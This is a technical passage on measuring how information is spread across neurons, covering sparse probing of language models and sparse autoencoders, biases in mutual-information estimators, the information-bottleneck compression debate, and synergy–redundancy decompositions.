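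The inhibitory cells, which dampen the activity of others, were especially informative. Eight of them reached 83.7%. It took 65 excitatory cells to do as well when they were added starting with the least informative, but the eight best excitatory cells reached 85.4% on their own. Across nine animals, the information reached its maximum with about ten cells, or 28% of those recorded, which is still a small group but a less extreme result than the single experiment suggests.

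This result is compatible with the one from mouse visual cortex. Telling two whiskers apart takes 1 bit, while identifying one of 32 orientations takes 5, which a handful of on/off cells could provide only if they were extremely reliable. The rats' cells also shared noise, which limits what a larger group can add. When Reyes-Puerta and colleagues shuffled trials to remove the shared noise, decoding from all the cells improved by 2.1% at low rates of whisker movement and by 5.4% at ten movements per second. The number of units to score together therefore depends on the label being decoded as well as on the brain area or layer.

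### Superposition in language models

Language models also seem to use both kinds of code. Under superposition, a single neuron carries little information about any one of the properties that share it, but a combination of neurons can still identify a property precisely.

Suppose a neuron responds to the phrase "social security" and also to 1% of all other word pairs, and that one pair in 10,000 is "social security". When the neuron is active, there is only a 1% chance that the phrase is present. If three such neurons have unrelated other triggers, the chance that all three respond to any other word pair is one in a million, so when all three are active, there is a 99% chance that the phrase is present. A thousand neurons form 166 million different triples, so a layer has room for many such codes, although they interfere with one another if too many are active at once.

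Gurnee and colleagues found a real case of this in 2023. They searched the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms such as "social security" and "prime factors". Many neurons looked almost perfect on the test data, where the alternatives were phrases that contained just one of the two words. On a much wider sample of text, the same neurons responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases. But adding up the activity of three neurons in one layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else.

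Their method is sparse probing, in which a linear probe may use at most k neurons. Varying k shows how concentrated a property is. They ranked neurons by mutual information, by the difference between class averages, and by the size of each neuron's weight in a probe trained on the whole layer. They also introduced two methods that consider neurons jointly. One repeatedly trains a probe and keeps only the neurons with the largest weights, going from 256 neurons down to one. The other finds the provably best set of neurons, but is feasible only for small k.

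To save time, both joint methods first discard neurons whose averages differ little between the classes. The "provably best" set is therefore the best only among neurons that pass this marginal ranking. With enough data, this filter should do little harm when a property is concentrated, but it could remove most of the weak neurons in the example at the start of this section.

In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues mostly found combinations of neurons in which each neuron responds to many things. The weights in the first quarter of the layers are consistent with this, since strong input weights and negative biases would keep a neuron silent unless several inputs activate it together. In middle layers, they found neurons that seem to respond to a single kind of context, such as French text, Go code, or US patent documents. They stress that they can't prove a neuron responds to only one thing,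 because a second trigger could be too rare to appear in a sample.

On average, larger models represented properties with fewer neurons, but there were exceptions. A small model may have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron is more specialised.

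For the same reason, a probe that works poorly with one neuron and well with several does not prove superposition. Without superposition, a model could still represent athletes with a separate neuron for each sport, or a living female soccer player with one neuron each for "living", "female" and "soccer". The analyst can recognise the first arrangement because only one of the neurons is active for each athlete. In the second, all three neurons are active together, as they would be in superposition, so the analyst has to check what else each one responds to.

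### Sparse probing with autoencoders

If sparse autoencoders undo superposition, a few latents should be enough to detect a property spread over many neurons. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they trained a linear probe on the k latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

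Accuracy improved as k grew, so the information was often spread over more than a few latents. Whether there were 16,000 or a million latents to choose from made relatively little difference. Probes on latents offered no overall advantage over ordinary probes on the model's activations. When the researchers used validation data to choose a method for each task, they selected a probe on latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on test data was slightly lower than when those probes were left out. The result was similar with few training examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

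One task shows how a marginal ranking can add irrelevant latents. The probe had to detect the phrase "living room", and the eight top-ranked latents included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the probe on texts whose language they had changed. Using only the living-room latent instead of all eight raised the AUC by 0.024. The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

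Good performance with a few latents is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders in which either the latents' directions or the patterns that activate them stayed at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.69 on a standard sparse-probing test, while fully trained ones scored 0.72. The dictionaries for one of the models had 73,728 latents, and with that many, some will track almost any label fairly well by chance. A sparse probe's score therefore needs to be compared with the score from a random dictionary of the same size.

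Sparse probing remains a common test for new kinds of dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the top one or five latents on the same 113 tasks and finds that its method, designed to give more consistent results between training runs, performs about as well as the best autoencoders. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is more informative because it compares probes on one, two and five latents with probes on all the latents and on the original activations. If five latents do much worse than all of them, the property is spread over many latents. If all the latents do worse than the original activations, the autoencoder has probably lost some of the information. The paper's modified autoencoder kept as much information as the ordinary one but did not concentrate it in fewer latents.

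### Plotting accuracy against set size

An analyst can find out which kind of code a layer uses by plotting accuracy against the number of units.

1. Divide the data into three parts, one for ranking the units, one for training probes and one for testing them.
2. Rank the units on the first part.
3. For set sizes such as 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, train a probe on the top-ranked units, on the bottom-ranked units and on many random sets.
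4. Plot the accuracy of each on the test data, together with that of a probe on all the units.
5. Repeat everything, including the ranking, with shuffled labels to see what chance alone would produce.

The next table shows what to expect from three hypothetical layers of 401 units, assuming the ranking is correct and the probe combines the units as well as possible. In the concentrated layer, nine units are each right 75% of the time with independent errors, and the rest are useless. In the distributed layer, every unit is right 55% of the time with independent errors. In the redundant layer, every unit is a good but imperfect copy of one signal that is right 80% of the time.

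| Units in the probe | Concentrated | Distributed | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 9 | 95% | 62% | 80% |
| Random 9 | 55% | 62% | 80% |
| Random 101 | 77% | 84% | 80% |
| Bottom 101 | 50% | 84% | 80% |
| All 401 | 95% | 98% | 80% |

If the top-ranked curve rises steeply and the bottom-ranked curve stays at chance, as in the concentrated layer, scoring units individually has identified the right ones. If all the curves rise slowly and keep rising, the code is distributed, and the analyst should score the layer as a whole. If all the curves level off early at the same height, the units are interchangeable. In the redundant layer, the top nine units are enough to predict the property, but it would be wrong to call them "the" units for it, because the bottom nine do equally well. Most real layers will fall between these three cases.

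The bottom-ranked curve is easy to leave out, but the top-ranked and random curves can't replace it. For example, the advantage of *NeuroActiSep*'s top-ranked neurons over random ones could shrink as the sets grow because the random sets gradually pick up a few good neurons, or because nearly all the neurons carry a little information. A probe on the lowest-ranked neurons would help distinguish between these explanations.

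A curve of accuracy against the number of randomly chosen units can show a false plateau, as Lebedev demonstrated with simulated cells. When he drew random sets from 50 cells, accuracy seemed to level off as the sets approached 50. When he drew sets of the same sizes from 5,000 similar cells, accuracy kept rising. The apparent plateau came from overlap, since any two sets of 49 cells out of 50 share at least 48. Two random sets that each contain a tenth of the units share only about a tenth of their members, so the curve is more trustworthy up to roughly that size.

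Averaging over random sets can also hide a code concentrated in a few cells. Lebedev simulated 50 cells of which only one was informative, and average accuracy still rose smoothly with set size, because larger sets are more likely to include that cell. If the informative cell is right 90% of the time, the best possible decoder would average 70% on random sets of 25. About half the sets would include the cell and score 90%, and the rest would score 50%. Plotting each set as a dot makes this split obvious.

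The curve for the top-ranked units depends on the number of candidates. In Lebedev's simulations, the best 30 to 50 cells did practically as well as the whole population, but the best cells from a population of 5,000 outperformed the best cells from a population of 500. An analyst who reports that ten neurons are enough should therefore also report how many they chose from.

If performance falls as units are added, that suggests a shortage of data. In monkey S, the performance of the greedy ensembles for attended location peaked and then declined, which Backen and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The later units may be uninformative, or the probe may have had too few trials to learn what they add. Retraining on half the data helps distinguish these explanations. If the peak moves to a smaller set, the number of trials is limiting performance, and the analyst can't yet say how many units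 carry the information.

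## Choosing an estimator of mutual information

An analyst has to estimate mutual information from a sample, and two estimators can rank the same units in opposite orders. A poor estimator can also make a useless unit look informative.

### Counting in bins

The plug-in estimator is the simplest. The analyst sorts a unit's activity into bins, counts how often each bin occurs with each label, and inserts the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* finds in simulations that the result is too high on average. The error shrinks with more samples and grows with more bins.

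Even a useless unit will, by chance, be active slightly more often with one label than with another, and any such difference adds to the plug-in estimate of mutual information. Since the estimate can't be negative, these errors don't average out to zero.

To find the size of the error, start with entropy. Let p be the true probability of a bin and p̂ its observed frequency in N independent samples. The bin contributes −p̂ log₂ p̂ to the estimated entropy. This function curves downward, so random errors in p̂ lower its average value. To a good approximation, the loss is half the curvature, 1/(p ln 2), times the variance of p̂, p(1 − p)/N, which comes to

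(1 − p) / (2N ln 2).

Summing this over K bins gives (K − 1)/(2N ln 2), because the probabilities add up to 1. The estimated entropy is too low by about that many bits.

Mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), and these three terms have R, S and RS possible values. Combining their errors shows that the estimated information is too high by

[(RS − 1) − (R − 1) − (S − 1)] / (2N ln 2) = (R − 1)(S − 1) / (2N ln 2).

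Treves and Panzeri, in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, calculated the average bias as a series in 1/N, and this is its leading term.

The bias can reverse the ranking of two units. Suppose half of all texts are in French. One unit carries no information about the language, but its activity varies continuously and the analyst divides it into 30 bins. The other unit is either on or off and carries 0.05 bits, which means that guessing the language from its state would be correct about 63% of the time. The table gives the average score that the formula predicts for each unit.

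| Number of texts | Useless unit, 30 bins | Informative unit, 2 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.105 bits | 0.054 bits |
| 400 | 0.052 bits | 0.052 bits |
| 2,000 | 0.010 bits | 0.050 bits |

With 200 texts, the useless unit scores higher in roughly nine samples out of ten. The problem is worse when the analyst picks the best of many candidates. Among 9,216 useless neurons in 30 bins each, the top score would typically be about 0.24 bits, not far below the 0.278 bits of the French neuron in the first section.

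Using the same number of bins for every unit mostly prevents this reversal, but not entirely, because the bias depends on how many bins contain data. *Describing complex cells in primary visual cortex*, a neuroscience study, used several bin resolutions to score features known to be uninformative, then subtracted from each real score the bias expected for its number of occupied bins.

Equal bins also don't help an analyst who compares sets with different numbers of neurons. Ten on/off neurons have 1,024 possible patterns. With 200 texts and two labels, the formula gives a bias of 3.7 bits, which is impossible because the label has only 1 bit of entropy. The formula no longer applies because most patterns occur once or never. Each observed pattern then seems to determine its label, and the estimate approaches 1 bit whether or not the neurons carry information about the label.

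### Correcting the bias

The obvious correction is to subtract the formula's value from the score. Applied to entropies, this is the Miller–Madow correction. *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures* (Panzeri and Treves, 1996) derives the leading terms of the bias for several measures and ways of preparing the data. In the example with 200 texts, subtraction brings the average scores back to 0 and 0.05 bits. It doesn't reduce the scatter, though, so the useless unit would still score higher in about one sample out of ten.

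Corrections can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In a simulation in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, the plug-in estimate needed about 100 trials per stimulus for every possible response, while two corrected versions needed about three. In *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007) recommend combining a general correction with a procedure that shuffles cells' responses across trials. They report that the resulting estimate is unbiased even with one trial per stimulus for every possible response.

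Another common method is to shuffle the labels, recompute the score, and subtract the average of the shuffled scores. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* uses 100 shuffles and notes that the corrected value is slightly too low when the true information is high. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* reports a severe underestimate in its simulation. Shuffling spreads each label's responses over more bins, which makes the shuffled data harder to sample than the real data.

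For example, suppose a unit uses 15 of its 30 bins only for French texts and the other 15 only for the rest, so that its bin determines the language. With 200 texts, its plug-in score is almost exactly the correct 1 bit. After shuffling, both labels occur in all 30 bins and the score is about 0.105 bits. Subtracting this from the original score gives about 0.9 bits, which is too low. Shuffled scores are therefore better for testing whether a unit carries any information than for correcting the score of a strong one.

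### Measuring distances between samples

Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid fixed bins. The most common is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, who published it in 2004. Here is how a version for labels works with 1,000 texts, half of them French:

1. Take one French text and find the French text with the third most similar activity. The number three is a setting, k.
2. Count all the texts, in any language, whose activity is at least as similar. Call this number m.
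3. Compute log₂[(k/500) / (m/1,000)].
4. Repeat for every text, using texts in the same class as neighbours, and average the results.

If the activity is unrelated to the language, m will be around 6, because about half the nearby texts will be French. The logarithm is then 0. If all the nearby texts are French, m is 3 and the logarithm is 1 bit. The actual estimator replaces the logarithms with a similar function that corrects for small counts.

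A nearest-neighbour estimator uses small neighbourhoods where there are many samples and large ones where there are few, so it can capture fine detail where the data support it. However, stretching or squeezing a unit's activity changes the distances and can change the estimate, even though the true information stays the same. Sparse-autoencoder latents cause another problem because they are exactly 0 on most tokens, so the distance to the nearest neighbour is often 0. An analyst can handle this by treating "silent" as a separate category or by using a version of the estimator designed for mixed discrete and continuous data.

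KSG works well for one or a few units but is unreliable for large groups. Even with only two levels of activity per neuron, 20 neurons have about a million possible combinations to sample. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, write that traditional methods often fail when the two variables have more than about ten dimensions in total. They tested KSG on two 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits. Even with 16,384 samples, its estimates remained between 1 and 2.8 bits.

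### Training a network to find the dependence

Neural estimators were designed for such cases. They train a network called a critic, which assigns a number T(x, y) to each pair of values. For any critic, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives a lower bound:

I(X; Y) ≥ E[T over real pairs] − ln E[eᵀ over mismatched pairs].

E stands for an average, and a mismatched pair combines x from one sample with y from another. The result is in nats, where 1 nat is 1.44 bits. Training adjusts the critic to maximize the right-hand side, which equals the mutual information for the best possible critic. This method is called mutual information neural estimation (MINE).

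A few rare pairs with a very large T can dominate the average of eᵀ, and a finite sample will often miss them. The estimate then comes out too high and varies a lot between batches. A variant called SMILE reduces the variation by capping T.

InfoNCE, a more stable alternative, compares each real pair with the mismatched pairs in the same batch. For a batch of B pairs, the estimate is the average over i of

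log [ e^T(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ( (1/B) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ, yⱼ) ) ].

In InfoNCE, the sum in the denominator includes the numerator, so with a batch of size B the ratio can't exceed B and the estimate can't exceed log₂ B bits. The limit is 7 bits for a batch of 128, and doubling the batch raises it by only 1 bit. When the true value was 8 bits, Abdelaleem and colleagues found that InfoNCE levelled off near 7, while SMILE gave far too high an estimate on large samples. The limit is irrelevant for a yes/no label, which has at most 1 bit, but it matters when an analyst estimates the mutual information between two whole layers.

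No better choice of bound would remove the difficulty entirely. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that produces a lower bound from N samples and is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. They proved that, for N of at least 50, such a bound will be no higher than

2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. A million samples can therefore guarantee about 47 bits at most. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take roughly 90 trillion samples.

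Suppose an analyst draws 1,000 values of a variable and never sees the same value twice. The variable might have 10³⁰ equally likely values, for an entropy of almost 100 bits. But if it had only a hundred million, for an entropy of 27 bits, a sample of 1,000 would still contain no repeats 99.5% of the time. A guaranteed lower bound on entropy has to hold in both cases, so it can't exceed 27 bits. Since mutual information can't exceed entropy, the same limit applies to a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information.

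McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. Their theorem rules out only guarantees that hold for every distribution, so accurate estimates are still possible. They suggest estimating mutual information as the difference between two entropies, each calculated from the loss of a trained predictor. This estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but it can be realistic when the mutual information is large. The estimates for text blocks in an earlier section, which reached about 2,000 bits, were calculated this way.

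### What a probe can extract

Analysts who study language models usually train a probe instead, and a probe's loss also gives an estimate in bits. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the probe assigns to label y when the activity is x. Its average loss on new data, in bits, is the average of −log₂ q(y | x) for the correct labels. This loss, the cross-entropy, can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty H(Y | X), apart from sampling error. Therefore

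H(Y) − loss ≤ I(X; Y).

For the best probe of a given type, such as the best linear probe, the left-hand side is the information that this type of probe can extract. Researchers call this usable information, and it can be far below the mutual information. In the first section's example, the label is present when the neuron's activity is 0 or 2 but not when it is 1. A linear probe extracts none of the 0.918 bits of mutual information, while a small nonlinear probe extracts all of them.

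Whether mutual information or the information a linear probe extracts is the better measure depends on the question. Processing can't add information about the label, but it can make the information easier to use. In the XOR example, a linear probe on A and B extracts nothing, but once a neuron computes their XOR, a linear probe on that neuron extracts the whole bit. Mutual information with the label is the same before and after this computation, so it can't show that the network has done anything useful.

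A linear probe with more neurons than training texts can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones, so an estimate based on its training loss can be a full bit when the true value is zero. On new texts, an overconfident probe can have a loss greater than H(Y), which makes the estimate, H(Y) minus the loss, negative. An estimate near zero may mean only that the probe was too simple or had too little data. But a clearly positive estimate is trustworthy if there are enough new texts to measure the loss well, because a probe's failures to learn can only lower the estimate.

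### A compression phase that came from the bins

The best-known conclusion that depends on an estimator is about how neural networks learn. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on 4,096 input patterns, each with a yes/no label. They treated each layer as a single variable T and tracked its mutual information with the input, I(X; T), and with the label, I(T; Y), during training. They calculated both by sorting each neuron's activity into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1.

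They reported two phases. Both quantities rose at first, as the network fitted the data. Then the information about the input fell for a long time, which they called compression. This agreed with the information bottleneck theory, in which a good representation keeps what matters for the label and discards the rest. They proposed that compression explains why deep networks do well on new data.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe et al. (2018) reproduced the compression phase with the original code, then changed the activation function from tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1, to ReLU, which has no upper limit. With ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training and there was no compression phase.

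They explained the difference with a single neuron that receives a normally distributed input x and computes tanh(wx). Because each input falls into exactly one bin, the binned information equals the entropy of the binned activity, which can be calculated exactly. With 30 bins, it is about 2.6 bits for a weight w of 0.1, 4.9 bits for a weight of 1, and 2.0 bits for a weight of 10. A small weight keeps the activity in a few bins near zero, a medium one spreads it over all the bins, and a large one pushes most of it into the two end bins. Training tends to increase the weights, so the binned information rises and then falls.

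A tanh neuron with a non-zero weight never loses information about its input, because tanh(wx) determines x exactly, and the true mutual information is infinite. The apparent loss comes from the bins used in the measurement, which are not part of the network. Saxe et al. (2019) trace the compression claims to the assumptions researchers make to get a finite value. They also found that networks can generalise well without compressing, and that compression does not guarantee good generalisation.

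*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg et al., 2018) extended this argument to whole networks. If a network has no internal randomness and its activation function always increases, as tanh does, then different inputs almost always produce different activity. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, every layer carries exactly 12 bits of information about the input throughout training. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the curves approached 12 bits. The rise and fall in the original plots must therefore be estimation error.

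The binned estimate is a poor estimate of mutual information but a reasonable measure of clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to each neuron, which makes the true information finite and lets it change. In one such network, they found real compression. It happened when inputs from the same class moved so close together that the noise made them hard to tell apart. The binned estimate followed the same trend as the true information.

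Goldfeld and colleagues' noisy network reached 97% accuracy on test data. With a constraint that kept the weights from growing, it reached 98% and the compression almost disappeared. Compression is therefore not necessary for good performance. Even with noise, the measurements took a lot of computation. In theory, one of the plots needed four billion samples, but they used four million after checking that more made no difference.

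The ReLU result also depended on the estimator. Saxe and colleagues had set the range of the bins by the largest activity that any unit reached during training, so less active layers occupied only a few bins. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points to this as a source of error. With bins that adapt to each layer's activity, the curves looked significantly different, and the paper reports compression. The general claim that ReLU networks don't compress is therefore no safer than the claim it replaced.

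### Recent work on binary and ReLU networks

Two studies from 2026 avoid arbitrary bins by using networks whose activity is naturally discrete. In one, *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks with on/off neurons, so the information each layer carries about the input is finite. Because the input determines the activity, this information equals the entropy of the layer's on/off patterns. Its plug-in estimate is therefore too low, whereas plug-in estimates of information about a label are usually too high.

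In a test with 1,000 samples of independent on/off variables, the estimated entropy was accurate for up to about seven variables. With more variables the estimate was too low, and it eventually levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, because 1,000 samples can contain at most 1,000 different patterns. The true entropy of twenty fair coins, for example, is 20 bits. Nothnagel and Geiger conclude that 800 samples are enough for layers of about seven neurons, and 10,000 for layers of about ten. An earlier study analysed layers of 20 neurons with 60,000 samples, although such a layer has about a million possible patterns.

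Within this safe range, they found compression in every group of experiments, and it usually reduced the information by at least a quarter. But the rank correlation between the remaining information and validation accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the dataset and architecture. A negative value means that more compressed layers went with better performance. A layer can lose information by discarding irrelevant details or by failing to learn, so one wouldn't expect a consistent sign. These networks do compress information in the literal sense, but this doesn't explain why networks generalise.

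*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) uses the fact that each ReLU neuron is either active or silent. The on/off pattern up to a given layer assigns every input to a region, and the plug-in estimator can measure how much the region reveals about the label. This requires no choice of bins, but it doesn't remove the sampling problem. In wide networks nearly every input falls in its own region, so the estimate rises to the entropy of the label whether or not the network has learned anything.

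The paper uses occupancy, the number of occupied regions divided by the number of samples, to measure how close an estimate is to this ceiling. When occupancy was below 0.05, four standard corrections changed the estimate by 0.03 to 0.11 bits on average. When it was above 0.9, Miller–Madow subtracted 5.4 bits on average, although the labels had at most 3.3 bits of entropy, so corrected values could be negative. The other three corrections barely changed the estimate, leaving it within 0.07 bits of the ceiling.

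The correction can be so large because the bias formula, (R − 1)(S − 1)/(2N ln 2), gives about 9/(2 ln 2), or 6.5 bits, when there are ten labels and as many regions as samples. The derivation assumed that every bin holds many samples, but here almost every bin holds one. No correction can supply information missing from the sample, so the analyst needs more data or fewer categories.

One experiment shows that a high mutual information estimate can mislead even when the information is real. Researchers trained a wide network on randomly permuted labels, so it couldn't learn the true classes, and its accuracy on them was 15.9%. The regions into which it divided the input space still had an estimated 2.43 of a possible 2.64 bits about the true labels. Nearby points tend to belong to the same class, so almost any fine division of the space is informative about the class. A trained network's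 high score should therefore be compared with the score of a network that hasn't learned the task.

### Detecting failure by subsampling

For large groups of units, Abdelaleem and colleagues propose a procedure meant to detect unreliable neural estimates. It uses the fact that bias depends on the sample size, while the true information does not.

1. Choose an estimator, normally InfoNCE, and a critic that compresses x and y separately into a few numbers each.
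2. Divide the data into γ equal parts that don't overlap, for γ from 1 to 10, and make an estimate from each part.
3. For each estimate, hold back some data during training. Find the point at which the estimate on the held-back data peaks, and record the estimate on the training data at that point.
4. Increase the number of values into which the critic compresses x and y until the estimates stop rising.
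5. Plot the estimates against γ. If they lie close to a straight line, extend the line to γ = 0, which corresponds to unlimited data, and report the value there with its margin of error.
6. If the plot is curved, drop the smallest parts and try again. If a straight line fits only for γ up to 5 or less, report that the estimate failed.

Step 3 departs from the normal practice of reporting performance on held-back data. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the held-back value is usually too low and that the training value was closer to the truth in their tests. An analyst who would rather underestimate mutual information than overestimate it could report the held-back value.

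They tested the procedure on the 500-dimensional data on which KSG had failed. The 4 shared bits came from only ten underlying variables, which two fixed networks had expanded to 500 dimensions each. With 256 samples, the procedure estimated 4.1 ± 0.2 bits. In another test, each pair of images showed different handwritten versions of the same digit, so the true mutual information was log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. With 16,384 pairs, the estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits.

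The small number of underlying variables is essential. When the same 4 bits were spread over 500 variables, estimates stayed far too low even with about 100,000 samples. This is a problem for a highly distributed code, in which a layer's information may lie in hundreds of weak signals.

A straight line also doesn't prove that an estimate is right. With 16,384 samples of the same 500-dimensional data, the procedure gave 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, three margins of error below the true value. In a benchmark where points lie along a spiral, a small critic gave 1.00 ± 0.06 bits and passed the numerical checks, although the true value was 1.47 and a larger critic gave 1.43. Subsampling can't detect that a critic misses the same structure at every sample size, because it only reveals errors that change with the amount of data.

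The procedure is also too slow to rank single neurons. Training one estimator on the digit images took about 20 seconds, and each value of γ takes about as long, so one plot takes over three minutes. Making one for each of 9,216 neurons would take three weeks on one processor. The procedure is better suited to a few whole layers or to sets of units the analyst has already selected.

### Matching the estimator to the data

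| Data | Reasonable first choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One on/off unit and a label | Plug-in with the bias subtracted | Few samples in which the unit is active |
| One continuous unit and a label | KSG, or plug-in with the same few bins for every unit | Ties in KSG, too many bins in plug-in |
| Two to ten units and a label | KSG or a nonlinear probe | Too few samples for the number of units |
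| A whole layer and a label | Linear and nonlinear probes, scored on new data | Information that the probes can't extract |
| Two whole layers | InfoNCE with subsampling | The log B ceiling, or too many underlying variables |
| Variables that follow a joint normal distribution | The exact formula based on correlations | Nonlinear dependence |

Plug-in scores with a few equal bins are usually good enough for a first ranking of thousands of neurons, provided there are many more samples than combinations of bin and label. Three checks that take little compute catch most of the serious errors.

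The first check is to repeat the whole analysis with shuffled labels, as for greedy selection and the accuracy curves in the previous section. If the label belongs to a whole text, the analyst should shuffle labels between texts rather than between tokens, because neighbouring tokens are not independent samples. Two hundred texts of 500 tokens each contain much less evidence about a text-level label than 100,000 separate texts.

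The next check is to repeat the estimate with half the data. In the earlier table, the useless and the informative unit both score 0.052 bits with 400 texts. With 200, the useless unit's score doubles to 0.105, while the informative unit's barely changes. Doubling the full-data score and subtracting the half-data score cancels the leading bias, which leaves 0 bits for the useless unit and 0.05 for the informative one. This check fails if the estimate has reached its maximum, the entropy of the label, because it will also be at that maximum with half the data. Shuffling reveals this problem because the shuffled score will be at the maximum too.

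The analyst should also try a second estimator with different weaknesses. A plug-in estimate for a group of units tends to be too high, and a probe scored on new data tends to be too low, so the true value probably lies between them. Agreement between two estimators that err in the same direction is weaker evidence. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* includes breast-cancer data with only 114 points for estimation. In its two widest networks, nearly every point had its own region. The paper warns that all the estimators are pushed towards the entropy of the label in this case, so their agreement is little evidence that they are accurate.

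## Measuring synergy and redundancy

Two units that carry different facts provide more information together than either does alone, so a high joint score doesn't show that they interact. The usual remedy, mentioned earlier for searching through pairs, is to subtract the single scores from the joint score:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) = synergy − redundancy.

Researchers call this difference interaction information or co-information, and some reverse its sign. It is 1 bit for the fair-coin XOR and −0.278 bits for the French neuron and its copy. A clearly positive value is good evidence of synergy, because redundancy can only lower the difference, but a value near zero is much harder to interpret.

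### When the net balance is zero

Suppose the target has two parts, whether a text is in French and whether its claim is true, which are independent and each true half the time. Two units both encode the language. The first also encodes a random bit A and the second a random bit B, and the claim is true when A XOR B is 1. Each unit alone has 1 bit of mutual information with the target, and the pair has 2 bits. The interaction information is therefore 0, even though the pair has 1 bit of redundancy about the language and 1 bit of synergy about the truth of the claim.

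Suppose one unit carries only the language and the other only the truth. The scores are again 1, 1 and 2 bits, but this time there is neither redundancy nor synergy, so no formula that uses only these three numbers can distinguish the two cases.

The O-information extends the idea to any number of variables. For n variables it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(X₁, …, Xₙ) + Σ [H(Xᵢ) − H(X₋ᵢ)],

where X₋ᵢ stands for all the variables except Xᵢ. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does. The formula singles out no target, so an analyst who has one includes it as one of the variables. Three copies of a coin toss give +1 bit, and two coins with their XOR give −1 bit. Put those six variables into one set and the O-information is 0, the same as for six unrelated coins.

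People use such summaries because the full decomposition quickly becomes too large to manage. It has 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three and more than 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas list the O-information as one practical way to avoid this problem, but they describe it as a net balance that does not separate synergy from redundancy.

### Two formulas for redundancy

Separating synergy from redundancy requires a definition of redundancy, and the choice of definition can determine the result. The simplest definition is minimum mutual information (MMI), which compares the mutual information each of two units has with the target and takes the smaller value as their redundancy.

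BROJA, named after the initials of the five researchers who proposed it, takes a longer route:

1. Tabulate how each unit relates to the target, one unit at a time.
2. Consider every joint distribution of the two units and the target that agrees with both tables.
3. Find the one in which the pair carries the least information about the target.
4. Subtract that minimum from the actual joint information. The remainder is the synergy.

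With XOR, each coin alone is independent of the target. Both tables are therefore consistent with all three variables being independent, so the minimum is 0 and the whole bit is synergy. The result is the same under MMI.

The formulas give completely different results for the three-language example in the first section, where neuron A is active only for French and neuron B only for German. Each neuron alone carries 0.918 bits of information about the language, and the pair together carries 1.585 bits. The table includes the Williams and Beer rule for comparison.

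| Formula | Redundancy | Unique to each neuron | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | 0.918 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Williams and Beer | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| BROJA | 0.252 | 0.667 | 0 |

MMI compares only how much information each neuron carries about the language. The two neurons have equal scores, so MMI counts their information as wholly shared, even though one neuron detects French and the other German. BROJA finds no synergy, because the language fixes the activity of both neurons and only one joint distribution therefore agrees with both tables. All 1.585 bits can be worked out from how each neuron relates to the language, without knowing how the neurons relate to each other.

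MMI always gives the largest redundancy that the scores allow. Since the scores fix the difference between synergy and redundancy, MMI also gives the largest possible synergy, which is the joint score minus the higher single score. A pair therefore has synergy under MMI whenever its joint score is higher than either single score, which is true of almost any two units that are informative but different.

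MMI is a good choice when all the variables follow a joint normal distribution and the target is a single number. As *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* explains, every formula that bases redundancy and unique information only on the one-unit tables then reduces to MMI. Otherwise, an analyst who would rather not choose a formula can report the range of possible synergy values, from the interaction information (or 0, if that is negative) to the MMI value. For the three languages, this range is 0 to 0.667 bits.

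### Synergy between useless units

Synergy depends on the joint score, which has the largest sampling bias. Suppose two units each have four equally common activity levels, and a yes/no label is unrelated to them, so all the true values are 0. With 100 samples, the table for each unit and the label has about 12 samples in each of its 8 cells, while the joint table for both units and the label has about 3 in each of its 32 cells.

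The previous section's plug-in formula gives an average bias of 15/(200 ln 2) = 0.108 bits for the joint score and 3/(200 ln 2) = 0.022 bits for each single score. The interaction information is therefore about 0.065 bits on average, which looks like synergy. MMI would give roughly 0.08 bits of synergy and 0.01 bits of redundancy. Averaging over thousands of such pairs reduces the scatter but not the bias.

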